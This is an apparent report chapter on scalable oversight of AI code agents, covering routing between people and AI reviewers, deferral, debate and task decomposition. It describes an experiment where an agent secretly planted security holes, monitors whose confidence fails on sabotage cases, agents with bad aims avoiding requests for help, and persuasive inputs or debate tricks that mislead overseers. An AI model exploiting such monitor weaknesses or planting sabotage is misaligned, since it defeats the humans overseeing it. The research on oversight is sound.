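In live work, the engineer will often see an AI system's opinion of a change before she gives her own. The team should test her both with and without that opinion, because advice can lead her to misjudge a change she would have judged correctly alone. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) found that people, including experts, followed wrong recommendations even on tasks they mostly got right. They did so less often when the recommendation was abnormal as well as wrong. Extra information about the system did not make them more accurate.

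A bigger worry is how people use advice on cases that are unfamiliar to the AI. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, trained simple models on part of a dataset and tested them on the same kind of case and on a kind they had never seen. Models that had learned from older defendants, for example, had to make predictions about defendants in their late teens and early twenties. For each of three tasks, the researchers recruited 1,296 online workers, who each judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. One group in each task worked without any AI help:

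| Task | People alone: familiar, then unfamiliar | AI alone: familiar, then unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Will a defendant break the terms of release before trial? | 60.9%, 55.9% | 68.4%, 55.0% |
| Will a defendant reoffend within two years? | 60.0%, 54.5% | 65.5%, 56.1% |
| What is the profession of the person in a short biography? | 63.5%, 68.4% | 84.1%, 76.6% |

On unfamiliar cases, the AI lost more accuracy than people did in every task. A perfect overseer would have overruled it more often on these cases, and only when it was wrong. In the pretrial task, people agreed less with its wrong predictions about young defendants, who were the unfamiliar cases, and there were weaker signs of this in the reoffending task. There was little sign of it in the biography task, where the unfamiliar cases were unusually short biographies. Liu and colleagues suggest that these gave people too little text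 to be sure of their own answer, so they may have relied on the AI. People with AI help never did significantly better than the AI alone, even on unfamiliar cases.

Some participants could also change details of a case and see how the prediction changed. In the two tasks about defendants, these participants were more likely to find the help useful, but they were no more accurate. The team should therefore not rely on engineers' opinions of whether a tool helps them. The online workers were not judges, and the models were far simpler than today's, so the effects may differ in size in code review.

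*Warnings and Endorsements* examined how people adjust an AI's numerical predictions. Participants should have adjusted more on cases unlike the AI's training data, but they adjusted by about the same amount on all cases. Those who saw a mix of ordinary and unusual cases ended up 143% to 176% further from the best prediction than those who saw only one kind. A warning on unusual cases cut that error by 35% on average, and adding a reassuring label on ordinary cases cut it by 49%. Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, likewise found that a score for how unfamiliar an input was to a medical model helped people decide when to trust the model.

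Without such help, people need some other way to judge the AI. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that when people get little feedback on an AI's performance, they rely on it more if it agrees with them on cases where they feel sure. This shortcut is sensible in Python, where the expert's confidence matches her results, but in Rust it could lead her to trust an agent because it shares her mistakes.

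### Weighting people by their test results

Once several overseers have taken a test, the team can give more weight to the judgments of those who did well. The best-known method is the mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model, which analysts have used to combine experts' estimates of quantities such as volcanic risk.

Each expert answers a set of questions to which the analyst knows the answers. For each quantity, the expert gives a low value that the truth should fall below only 5% of the time, a middle value with even odds on either side, and a high value that the truth should exceed only 5% of the time. If a well-calibrated expert answers 20 questions, about one true value should fall below the low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated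 expert would deviate at least as far from this pattern by chance. If five true values fall in each of the four ranges, the score is about 0.0001.

An expert could do well on calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model also includes an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. Calibration scores vary so much that one or two experts often dominate the panel. This weighting can be harsh, but overconfidence about quantities is very common. In the research that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, between 20% and 50% of true values fell outside ranges that should have missed only 2%.

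The decision analyst Robert Clemen objected that supporters had tested the weights on the same questions they had used to set them. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke met this objection by setting the weights on 80% of the questions and testing them on the rest. Weighted panels beat equally weighted ones in 26 of 33 studies on a measure that multiplies calibration by information. However, the weighted panels were less well calibrated on the new questions and scored higher because their ranges were much narrower. The result is therefore mixed for a team that mainly fears overconfidence.

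The weights also depend on the test questions being like the real ones. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) combined human and AI predictions using weights set on some topics and tested on another, and found that the relationship between human and AI judgments could change in ways that were hard to anticipate. An engineer's high weight on Python changes should not make her vote count for more on a Rust change.

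### Cases that the overseer cannot check

The Python expert cannot tell whether a redesigned encryption routine is secure, but she might be able to if an AI assistant explained the design and answered her questions. The team can test this with sandwiching, an experiment that the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The name refers to the AI's ability at the chosen task, which lies between that of its non-expert supervisors and that of experts.

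The non-experts use the method under test to try to get reliable work out of the AI, with no help from the experts. The experts then grade the result against what they would have achieved by supervising the AI themselves. For the encryption routine, the team would hire a cryptographer to grade the engineer's verdicts, but the cryptographer would not help her while she works.

Bowman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a very simple method on two hard question-answering tests: people questioned an AI system in conversation and then chose an answer. People using the system did better than either the system alone or people without it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two follow-up studies in fields that participants were unlikely to know, and found no overall advantage for the groups with assistance. So the team should not assume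 that an assistant will make its engineers competent in cryptography.

Most real work has no answer key. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), people without software expertise guided a model as it wrote the requirements for a program, and an expert who had not taken part judged the document. This setup is closer to the engineers' situation, but the result depends on the expert's judgment. The team would need to check the cryptographer's judgment too, for example by including a few routines with known weaknesses.

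Sandwiching can't be used where no expert exists, because nobody can grade the result. The team can test a method on problems that experts can still solve and hope that it also works on harder ones, but the hard-easy effect is a reason to doubt that the non-experts would notice if it failed.

Experts can sometimes help measure an AI's accuracy even when they do not know the right answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) considers problems that span so many specialities that no single expert can find the answer, though each may be able to rule out an option. A cardiologist might not know which of four diagnoses is right but be certain that one of them is wrong. If each of the three wrong options is equally likely to be the one ruled out, the AI will pick the excluded option in a third of its wrong answers. An AI that picks the excluded option on 8% of questions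 is therefore wrong on about 24% of them.

The estimate overstates the AI's accuracy if experts tend to rule out the most obviously wrong option, because a capable system will avoid that option too. The estimate also requires someone who can rule out at least one option. If no one can do that for the encryption routine, the routine stays marked "outside" for all eight engineers.

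## Deciding which cases go to which judge

The team still has to decide what to do with an encryption routine that none of the eight engineers can judge. For any change, it has four options: an engineer can decide, an engineer can escalate the change to a specialist, an AI reviewer can decide, or the team can take the safe default and leave the program as it is. Researchers call this choice "routing."

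### Comparing expected losses

The oldest routing rule, which Chow published in 1970, covers a single judge who may decline to answer. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and c for declining, the judge should answer only when more than 1 − c sure of being right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the judge should answer only when more than 80% sure, because at exactly 80% the expected penalty for answering is 0.2, the same as for declining. The penalty for declining can also vary from case to case, as in the version of the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023).

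Chow's rule sets a fixed penalty for declining a case, regardless of how accurate the next judge is. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced "learning to defer", which also accounts for the mistakes of the expert who receives the case. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) showed how to train such a system from samples of the expert's decisions. One part of the system answers cases and another chooses which to pass on.

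The engineers' team can apply the same idea with the test scores it already has. For each possible judge:

- expected loss = r × (1 − catch rate) × M + (1 − r) × false alarm rate × F + k

Here r is the chance that the change is faulty, M is the loss from letting a faulty change through, F is the loss from turning away a sound one, and k is the loss from asking the judge. The formula also covers the safe default, which stops every change, faulty or sound, so its catch rate and false alarm rate are both 100%.

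Suppose 5% of Rust changes are faulty and rejecting a sound one costs $1,000. The Python expert's rates come from her Rust test, and the other figures are invented. The last three columns show the expected loss per change for three values of M.

| Option | Catch rate, false alarm rate | Cost of asking | M = $10,000 | M = $50,000 | M = $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve unread | 0%, 0% | $0 | $500 | $2,500 | $10,000 |
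| Python expert | 44%, 20% | $20 | $490 | $1,610 | $5,810 |
| AI reviewer | 70%, 10% | $1 | **$246** | $846 | $3,096 |
| Rust specialist | 90%, 4% | $200 | $288 | **$488** | $1,238 |
| Safe default | 100%, 100% | $0 | $950 | $950 | **$950** |

The AI reviewer is the best choice when a fault would be cheap, the specialist when it would be costly, and the safe default when it would be disastrous. The Python expert is never the best choice. When a fault costs $10,000, her review is worth only $10 more than no review.

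*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are known exactly, which is impossible in practice. But the team only needs to know which option is cheapest, so rough figures are enough when the options differ widely in cost. The specialist is much cheaper than the Python expert in all three columns. The AI reviewer's lead in the first column is fragile, because the specialist would be cheaper if the AI's true catch rate were 60%.

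These figures are averages for a type of change. A router could in principle do better by picking out the individual changes where a person is right and the AI is wrong. Three recent studies tested whether this works, mostly by using the AI's confidence in each answer.

### Fact-checking, where combining worked

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had an AI fact-checker and paid raters judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The AI, which could use a search engine, judged each sentence up to 50 times. Its most common verdict counted as its answer, and the share of attempts that gave that verdict counted as its confidence. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while the majority vote of raters working without AI help was right on 80.6%.

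The router kept the AI's verdict when the AI's confidence was above 62% and used the human vote for the other 280 sentences. On those 280, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. People therefore got about 30 more sentences right than the AI would have, which raised accuracy on the whole set by 1.6 points, to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off after seeing how different cut-offs performed on these same sentences, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it is.

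Jain and colleagues attribute the success to the AI's fairly well-calibrated confidence and to the fact that human accuracy fell less than the AI's on the sentences where the AI was unsure. Both conditions are necessary. If people had found those sentences just as hard, the router could still have identified where the AI was likely to be wrong, but sending those sentences to people would not have improved accuracy.

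### Two broader tests

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried the same approach on 1,886 items from nine sources. They compared OpenAI's GPT-5-mini with 420 paid raters, who were not experts in the subjects. Human accuracy on the test items ranged from 12.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, to 83.3% on conversations in which an AI tutor might be manipulating a student. The manipulation task was the only one where people beat the AI, which scored 81.7%.

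The researchers dropped one source because the AI got almost everything in it right, then set their routing thresholds on 40% of the remaining items and tested them on the other 952. The AI alone scored 68.9%, people alone scored 49.9%, and the best router scored 69.3%. The router's gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone is about four items, far too few to distinguish from chance in a study of this size. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even a perfect router could have gained at most 8.9 points.

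Shi and colleagues found more room for improvement in their study of 3,957 safety-related items, because people and the AI were about equally accurate. They call the share of items where people are right and the AI is wrong the opportunity, and the share where people are wrong and the AI is right the risk. For committees of three raters and Anthropic's Sonnet model, the items divided as follows:

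| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) |
| People wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% |

Sending an item to people corrects the AI if the item belongs to the opportunity and replaces a right answer with a wrong one if it belongs to the risk. In the other two cells the choice makes no difference. So:

- accuracy with routing = AI accuracy + opportunity captured − risk incurred

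A perfect router would get all of the opportunity and none of the risk, scoring 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%. A router that assigned each case by coin toss would get half the opportunity and half the risk, scoring about 63.9%, which is worse than using the AI for every case.

Real routers did little better than that. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–AI pair. Even when they picked the best routing policy for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the more accurate member of each pair. Across all test items pooled, the best router between Sonnet and unassisted people gained about one point over Sonnet alone, out of a possible gain of roughly 12.

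Fact-checking was again a partial exception. Routing between Sonnet and unassisted people raised accuracy on search questions from 81.2% to 86.2%, and Xu and colleagues' largest gain without AI assistance also came on search questions. But in Shi and colleagues' study, Gemini was already right on 89.2% of the search questions, and routing added almost nothing.

### Why confidence picks the wrong cases

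Routing cases by the AI's confidence works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. To test this, researchers measure how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance would give 50%. Shi and colleagues found 73% for Sonnet's stated confidence and 68% for Gemini's. Human confidence, measured by agreement among the raters, was an even weaker guide, at 64%.

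Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's confidence was useless on three sets of conversations that might involve deception or sabotage. They tried 39 ways of calculating it, and all gave results close to 50%. In one set, the model was wrong about 40% of the time while remaining highly confident. Better calibration can't fix this, because the confidence scores would still barely distinguish the model's correct judgments from its incorrect ones.

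An AI being unsure also doesn't mean a person will do better. Shi and colleagues looked at items where at most three of Sonnet's five answers agreed. Among the items where people and Sonnet disagreed, people were right more often on cultural knowledge (33 times to 17), but Sonnet was right more often on reasoning puzzles (17 times to 11).

The most worrying failures came when the AI gave the same wrong answer every time. Sonnet approved some unsafe household-robot tasks every time it was asked, so the router left 39 correct human refusals unused. Shi and colleagues also tried routing by the content of the question, using rules drawn from Xu and colleagues' results. Across the robot tasks and two sets of possibly deceptive behaviour, the confidence router and both versions of the content router missed the same share of available human corrections, about 59%. On the other five datasets, all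 three missed only 3% to 4%. But routers that captured more corrections also tended to overwrite more of the AI's right answers.

This suggests that a team worried about harm should not route on confidence alone. On short household tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, and Sonnet correctly refused two that people accepted. If either judge could stop a task, the robot would have refused all 50. It would also have refused 16 safe tasks on which the two disagreed, which seems a good trade if unsafe actions do much more harm than needless refusals. But a person has to look at every task, so the rule suits a few dangerous types of action.

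Pairing a model with a second AI works less well than pairing it with a person. Sonnet's errors overlapped more with Gemini's than either model's errors did with people's. A perfect router choosing between the two models would have scored 74.9% on the test items, compared with at least 78.1% when choosing between either model and people.

### Help that costs corrections

Giving people AI help may not improve their accuracy much, even where they are the weaker judge. Shi and colleagues tried two kinds of help. One showed raters three possible answers with reasons, and the other split the task into smaller questions, most of which the AI had already answered. The committees' overall accuracy was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with the first kind and 64.5% with the second.

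But people corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. On the items Sonnet got wrong, committees without help were right 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.6% for those who saw Sonnet's three suggestions. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of all items, so the opportunity fell from 0.347 × 36.7% = 12.7% to 0.347 × 20.6% = 7.1%. The second kind of help, which used Gemini, had a similar effect. The researchers had no record of assigning raters to the conditions at random, so some of the difference may come from which raters were in each condition.

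Xu and colleagues saw a related pattern on items where the AI was unsure. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was right but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could easily have been chance. A team that looks only at overall accuracy would miss this problem, because agreeing with a mostly correct AI raises average accuracy even though it removes the reason to have a person there.

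Jain and colleagues showed raters the search results and quotations that the AI had found, without its reasoning or verdict. On the sentences the router sent to people, this raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right and did not detectably lower it where the AI was wrong. With a majority vote of these raters, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did worse on the sentences the AI had got wrong.

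The evidence no longer helped in a later round, when raters had more practice and their unaided accuracy on the whole set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate overall. The engineers' team should therefore collect an engineer's own verdict before she sees the AI's, and retest any evidence display as she improves.

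### Agents that ask for help

An agent can also ask for help itself when a case looks unfamiliar, as Plaut proposes. Plaut's collaborators tested this in CoinRun, the game in which an agent had learned to run to the right-hand wall instead of collecting the coin. Their agent could hand control to an expert player at any moment for the rest of the level.

Several standard methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking at random at the start of a level, probably because a small coin in a new place barely changes the picture. Two simple methods did better. In one, the agent asked when it rated no single action clearly above the others. In the other, it asked with a small fixed probability at every step, so it was more likely to get help the longer a level went on. The second method works only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun, whereas an agent that quickly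 deleted the wrong database would do the damage before it asked.

A simpler method may work for language models. In 144 simulated tasks with tools such as web browsers, 12 models received instructions to quit if they could not rule out harm or lacked the information to act safely. Their average safety score, on a scale from 0 to 3, rose by 0.40, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Another AI model assigned the scores. The experiment did not compare these instructions with a general instruction to be careful, so the option to quit may not explain all of the improvement.

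When a single mistake could be permanent, an agent can't rely on trial and error instead of asking for help. Plaut gives the example of a choice between two unmarked actions, one of which leads to a good outcome for ever and the other to a bad one. The agent can't learn which is which by trying both, because the first choice is final. Plaut and colleagues proved that an agent with a mentor can do almost as well as the mentor while asking less and less often, provided that similar situations call for similar behaviour and the agent can measure the similarity exactly. Real agents can't measure it exactly, and they can be badly misled by apparent similarity. For example, a small change to a permission check can look like a harmless edit but have very different consequences.

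Plaut also accepts that an agent with bad aims would avoid asking, and presents the method as part of training, not as a way to catch such an agent later. For the same reason, the engineers' team can add a review when an agent asks for one, without ever dropping a review because the agent didn't ask.

### Penalising departures from a safe baseline

Another approach gives weaker overseers a collective brake on a stronger agent. In Overman and Bayati's *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), several overseers score each action the agent might take and also score a safe baseline action, such as doing nothing. For an action a:

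- penalty(a) = Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(baseline)|
- the system chooses the action with the highest U(a) − λ × penalty(a)

Here qᵢ is overseer i's score, U is how much the agent favours the action, and λ sets how cautious the system is. Suppose an agent rates a change at 0.9 and the baseline at 0.3. Three overseers' scores for the change differ from their scores for the baseline by 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1, so the penalty is 0.7. With λ = 0.5, the change scores 0.9 − 0.35 = 0.55 and goes ahead. With λ = 1, it scores 0.2 and the system keeps the baseline. The overseers don't have to agree on what the agent should do, but the system also penalises a change that they all consider much better than the baseline.

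After each action, the system adjusts its caution:

- new λ = λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't, α is the rate of harm the operator will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With η = 0.3 and α = 0.05, one harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and one harmless action lowers it by 0.015, so 19 harmless actions undo the effect of one harmful action. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss stays below α plus an amount that shrinks as decisions accumulate, even if an adversary chooses the cases.

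The method was tested on 300 real software problems. For each one, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a minimal, a medium and a thorough solution. Half the time, on average, it had secret instructions to put a security hole in the thorough solution. The minimal solution served as the baseline. Ten reviewers, all instances of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each solution after seeing it and four random files from the project.

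| Rule | Solutions with a planted hole | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the minimal solution | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always use the thorough solution | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets, but at a 5% target it lost most of the advantage of the thorough solutions. The target also needs to be chosen carefully, because in a team that handles 400 changes a day, 5% means 20 harmful changes a day, as many as the agents in the earlier example produced with no review.

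The proof requires the overseers to score every action other than the baseline at least slightly differently from it. If they all overlook a security hole, the system will miss it too, however cautious it is. The system must also learn whether each action did harm. Short delays in learning this make little difference, but a hole that stays hidden for years would count as a success and make the system less cautious. Overman and Bayati say the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. They tested only AI overseers, and people would struggle to supply 30 scores for every software problem.

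### Forty review hours for 400 changes

None of these rules gives the eight engineers more time. They have meetings and other work, and they get tired, so suppose each can review well for five hours a day. A review takes ten minutes, plus one minute to record the verdict and the reason.

- review time: 8 × 5 × 60 = 2,400 minutes
- reviews: 2,400 ÷ 11 ≈ 218

Engineers therefore leave at least 182 of the 400 changes unreviewed. They review even fewer when they slow down for hard cases. If 30 changes need 40 minutes each, those take half the day's time, leaving time for only 109 others. An agent that asked for help with 60% of its changes would send 240, more than the engineers could review even without slowing down.

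When engineers have this little time, their reviews should go where each minute reduces the expected loss most. On Python changes, the Python expert catches 80% of faults and has a false alarm rate of 6%. With the same costs as before, using her instead of the AI reviewer reduces the expected loss from $246 to $177 if a fault would cost $10,000, a saving of $69. If a fault would cost $50,000, the expected loss falls from $846 to $577, a saving of $269. The same 11 minutes of her time therefore save almost four times as much on the second change.

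A day's routing might look like this, with 250 changes inside some engineer's competence domain and 150 outside all of them:

| Type of change | Number | Route | Engineers' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside, and a fault would be cheap to undo | 100 | AI reviewer; engineers recheck 10 at random | 110 minutes |
| Inside, all others | 150 | An engineer tested on that type | 1,650 minutes |
| Outside, cheap to undo, and the AI reviewer has passed a test on the type | 90 | AI reviewer | none |
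| Outside, costly and urgent | 20 | Outside specialist; an engineer prepares each case | 300 minutes |
| Outside, all others | 40 | Safe default: the change waits | none |

This uses 2,060 minutes and leaves 340 for second opinions and emergencies. The random rechecks matter because a confidence-based router would never show the engineers a change the AI reviewer had confidently but wrongly approved.

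The 40 changes left waiting each day add up to 200 over a five-day week. The team can judge some of them by splitting them into smaller questions or having AI systems argue for and against them. It can also buy more specialist time or train an engineer in Rust. If none of that is enough, it should tell the agents to submit fewer changes of those types. The company chose the rate of 400 changes a day, and lowering it is better than letting tired engineers approve whatever is left at six o'clock.

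### When the safe default is unsafe

Rejecting a change by default is safe only if the program is already safe. Suppose attackers are exploiting a security hole and an agent submits a repair in Rust that no engineer can judge. Every hour of waiting exposes more customer data, so the $1,000 estimate for the cost of rejecting a sound change is far too low. If delay would cost $100,000, rejecting the repair by default has an expected loss of $95,000, and even a poor reviewer may be better than none.

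The mathematical results depend on the same assumption. Overman and Bayati's proof requires a baseline that does no harm, and in Plaut's model of an agent without a mentor, declining to act always has a value of zero. If the baseline is harmful, a system that becomes more cautious after each failure will choose it more often.

Overman and Bayati faced this problem in a second experiment, on text-based adventure games where doing nothing was not an option. They used the action with the fewest ethical violations as the baseline and counted only violations the agent could have avoided. In one game, setting a 10% target reduced the violation rate from 21.5% to 10.9%. A team can likewise look for the least harmful reversible action. For the security hole, that might mean switching off the affected feature until a specialist has checked the repair.

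The right default can also change partway through a task. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records between two databases may leave both incomplete. Before the agent starts, someone who understands both databases should decide where it can safely stop, and whether it should finish the move or restore the old copy if nobody answers its request for help.

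## Breaking hard cases into questions people can still answer

The redesigned encryption routine is still on hold because none of the eight engineers can tell whether it is secure. But several of them could tell whether it ever uses the same random number twice, which is a serious fault in many encryption schemes. If the answers to enough narrow questions like this established whether the routine is secure, the team could judge it.

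### Splitting up the question

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes factored cognition as dividing a hard task into subtasks, each of which people can solve in a manageable time. The Python expert might ask which published design the routine follows, where it gets its keys and what its error messages reveal. She gives each question to a colleague or an AI assistant and combines the answers.

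When a hard question is broken into smaller ones, the overseer has to judge whether each answer is right and whether the answers together settle the original question. The second judgment is harder. A weakness in a cryptographic system, for example, can lie in how two sound parts interact, and an overseer who knows no cryptography may never ask about it. Small chances of error also add up. If she needs ten right answers and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, she will get all ten only about 60% of the time.

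Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed using decomposition to train AI systems for tasks that people cannot evaluate directly. Their method, iterated amplification, repeats three steps:

1. A person answers a hard question by giving parts of it to copies of an AI model and combining their answers.
2. Developers train the model to produce the combined answer by itself.
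3. The person uses copies of the improved model to answer harder questions.

The person never has to judge a whole answer that is beyond them, but any mistake they miss in one round is passed on to the helpers they rely on in the next. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) calculated how often oversight would succeed in a related kind of chain, in which overseers supervise stronger and stronger systems. It measured strength on the Elo scale from chess, where a player with a 400-point lead is expected to win about 91% of the points. In the paper's examples, oversight succeeded less than 52% of the time when the final system was 400 points stronger than the first overseer.

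Breaking questions into smaller ones did not help people check an AI's answers in a large test. In *Confirmation bias*, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on surgery, two areas of law and the invented language Lojban. For each question, participants saw an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also got a list of smaller questions written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer. For a translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", the smaller questions were about the exact meanings of two Lojban verbs.

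People with the lists were right on 73% of questions and people without them on 74%. GPT-4 alone was right on 75%, and ten people working without AI help averaged 73%. The lists may simply have been poor, since experts thought only about 40% of the smaller questions were likely to help a non-expert.

More worryingly, the participants were surer of GPT-4's answer after their research than before, even when it was wrong, and a $15 bonus for each right answer did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Someone who confirms one claim in an answer may start to trust the rest of it.

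Breaking a hard case into smaller questions could easily make overconfidence worse, because an engineer who has confirmed nine harmless facts about an encryption routine will probably feel more confident about the tenth. She should write her questions before reading the AI agent's explanation of it, and start with those whose answers could show that the routine is unsafe.

### Showing the overseer almost nothing

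An input such as a clever argument could persuade an overseer to sabotage the work they are supposed to protect. Asking ten copies of that person would not help, because the same argument would persuade all ten. In *Universality and Security Amplification*, Paul Christiano calls such an input an attack and proposes breaking questions down until each piece is too simple to contain one.

The person then becomes a "low-bandwidth" overseer, who sees only inputs from a limited set. They can pass longer material to helpers without reading it. Christiano feels fairly safe relying on 10⁸ (100 million) queries to contain no attack and fairly unsafe with 10³⁰, and does not know where in between the danger begins. These limits leave very little to look at:

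| What the overseer sees | About 10⁸ possibilities | About 10³⁰ possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 or 8 |
| Lower-case letters in any order | 5 or 6 | 21 |
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 or 7 | 25 |

People could test the smaller set for attacks. Christiano estimates that ten people working full time, each writing a query every 30 seconds, could produce about 2 million queries a year. If they deliberately looked for dangerous ones, they might find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as a random search would, so a test equivalent to 100 million random queries is realistic. Nobody could test the larger set, because a computer that checked a billion inputs a second would need about 30 trillion years.

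Each part must also reveal little about the original question. "When did it happen?" could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or the consequences of the Spanish flu, so an attack hidden in the original question is unlikely to survive in that part. Christiano roughly calculates that if a question has 16 parts, each should leave out about five bits of information, so that it could have come from any of 32 equally likely original questions.

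People know a lot that they can't use when they see only a small piece of a question. A translator, for example, often has to see the whole sentence. Christiano accepts that translations would get worse if nobody saw more than a fragment, and that the group might eventually know no French and have to look everything up in a dictionary. The neonatal nurses who sensed an infection before they could explain why would also be unable to use their skill. Each piece would have so few possible inputs that developers could record a person's response to each one and use the list instead of the person. Any remaining expertise would have to be in explicit rules for combining the pieces.

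Such a system might also be too weak to compete with one whose overseers read whole documents, and its safety would help no one if developers abandoned it. Christiano hopes that enough of these limited overseers could still work out anything by drawing on outside information, but this is unproven.

Answers to harmless questions can also combine into a harmful plan. Suppose one helper answers "What does the user want?" and another answers "What would be best according to those values?" Together, their answers produce a plan that takes a rough guess about the user's wishes to an extreme. Someone has to understand why that is dangerous, and people who see only two words at a time can't learn this from what they see.

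The engineers cannot work with six letters at a time, but they can use a milder version of that limit. An engineer deciding whether a random number repeats can look at the ten relevant lines of code without seeing the agent's persuasive description of the whole change.

### Letting two AI systems argue

An engineer who doesn't know which small question matters could have AI systems look for it. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two equally capable systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge. Each system earns a reward for winning, so it has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal assumes that defending a lie is harder than refuting one.

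*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from code review. One AI system writes a large change, and another claims that a function in it returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system defends the function by tracing it step by step. Its opponent disputes one step, which uses a software library. The first system cites the library's documentation, and its opponent replies that the company's live system runs a different version of the library. An engineer can look up the version in a minute without understanding the rest of the change.

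In theory, debate can save the judge a lot of work. With two possible replies at each of 20 turns, more than a million debates are possible, but the judge reads only one. Irving and colleagues showed that with perfect debaters, a judge with limited time could settle problems far too large to check directly.

The first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used a small AI model as the judge. The judge had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels, and was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When two debaters chose the pixels, one arguing for a wrong digit, its accuracy rose to 88.9%. However, the debaters could not lie about what a pixel showed, and most arguments have no such guarantee.

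Human judges have done less well. In early experiments, short debates about a long text did not make people more accurate. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, found that debate did help on the same kind of question. Arnesen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, report three differences that may explain the better result: judges in the 2023 study could not read the text at all, could question the debaters, and could continue the debate until they were ready to decide.

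*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. The questions concerned little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, a single AI adviser argued for an answer the researchers had assigned to it, and accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The final scores are a fairer comparison than the gains because the debate group had more room to improve. The debate group's final score was also not far above guessing.

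Combining several judges' verdicts, weighted by confidence, gave the right answer 65.3% of the time after a debate, up from 45.8% before it. Letting the judges discuss the case among themselves did not improve accuracy. Across two of the experiments, people were right 61.3% of the time overall, but 75.0% of the time when they were at least 85% confident. Only about 28% of verdicts were that confident, so a team that accepted no others would have to send most cases elsewhere.

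An AI adviser that must defend a wrong answer half the time is a weak baseline for testing oversight methods. In practice, an engineer would usually see the answer the AI prefers, which is mostly right. In 2025 Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a leading AI model in which an oversight method had beaten simply showing people that answer. In their own experiment with 192 people, half read AI-written arguments for both possible answers before questioning a chatbot that was right three times out of four. Reading the arguments made them no more accurate overall, but they did better on the questions the chatbot got wrong. This may be useful where the main danger is a missed fault, although the researchers had not planned to compare results on those questions.

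Debaters can also win with rhetorical tricks. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read a debate about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a trick such as unnecessary jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 points on average (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Only 30% of participants correctly named the side using a trick. The researchers kept only tricks that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary debates may be less misleading.

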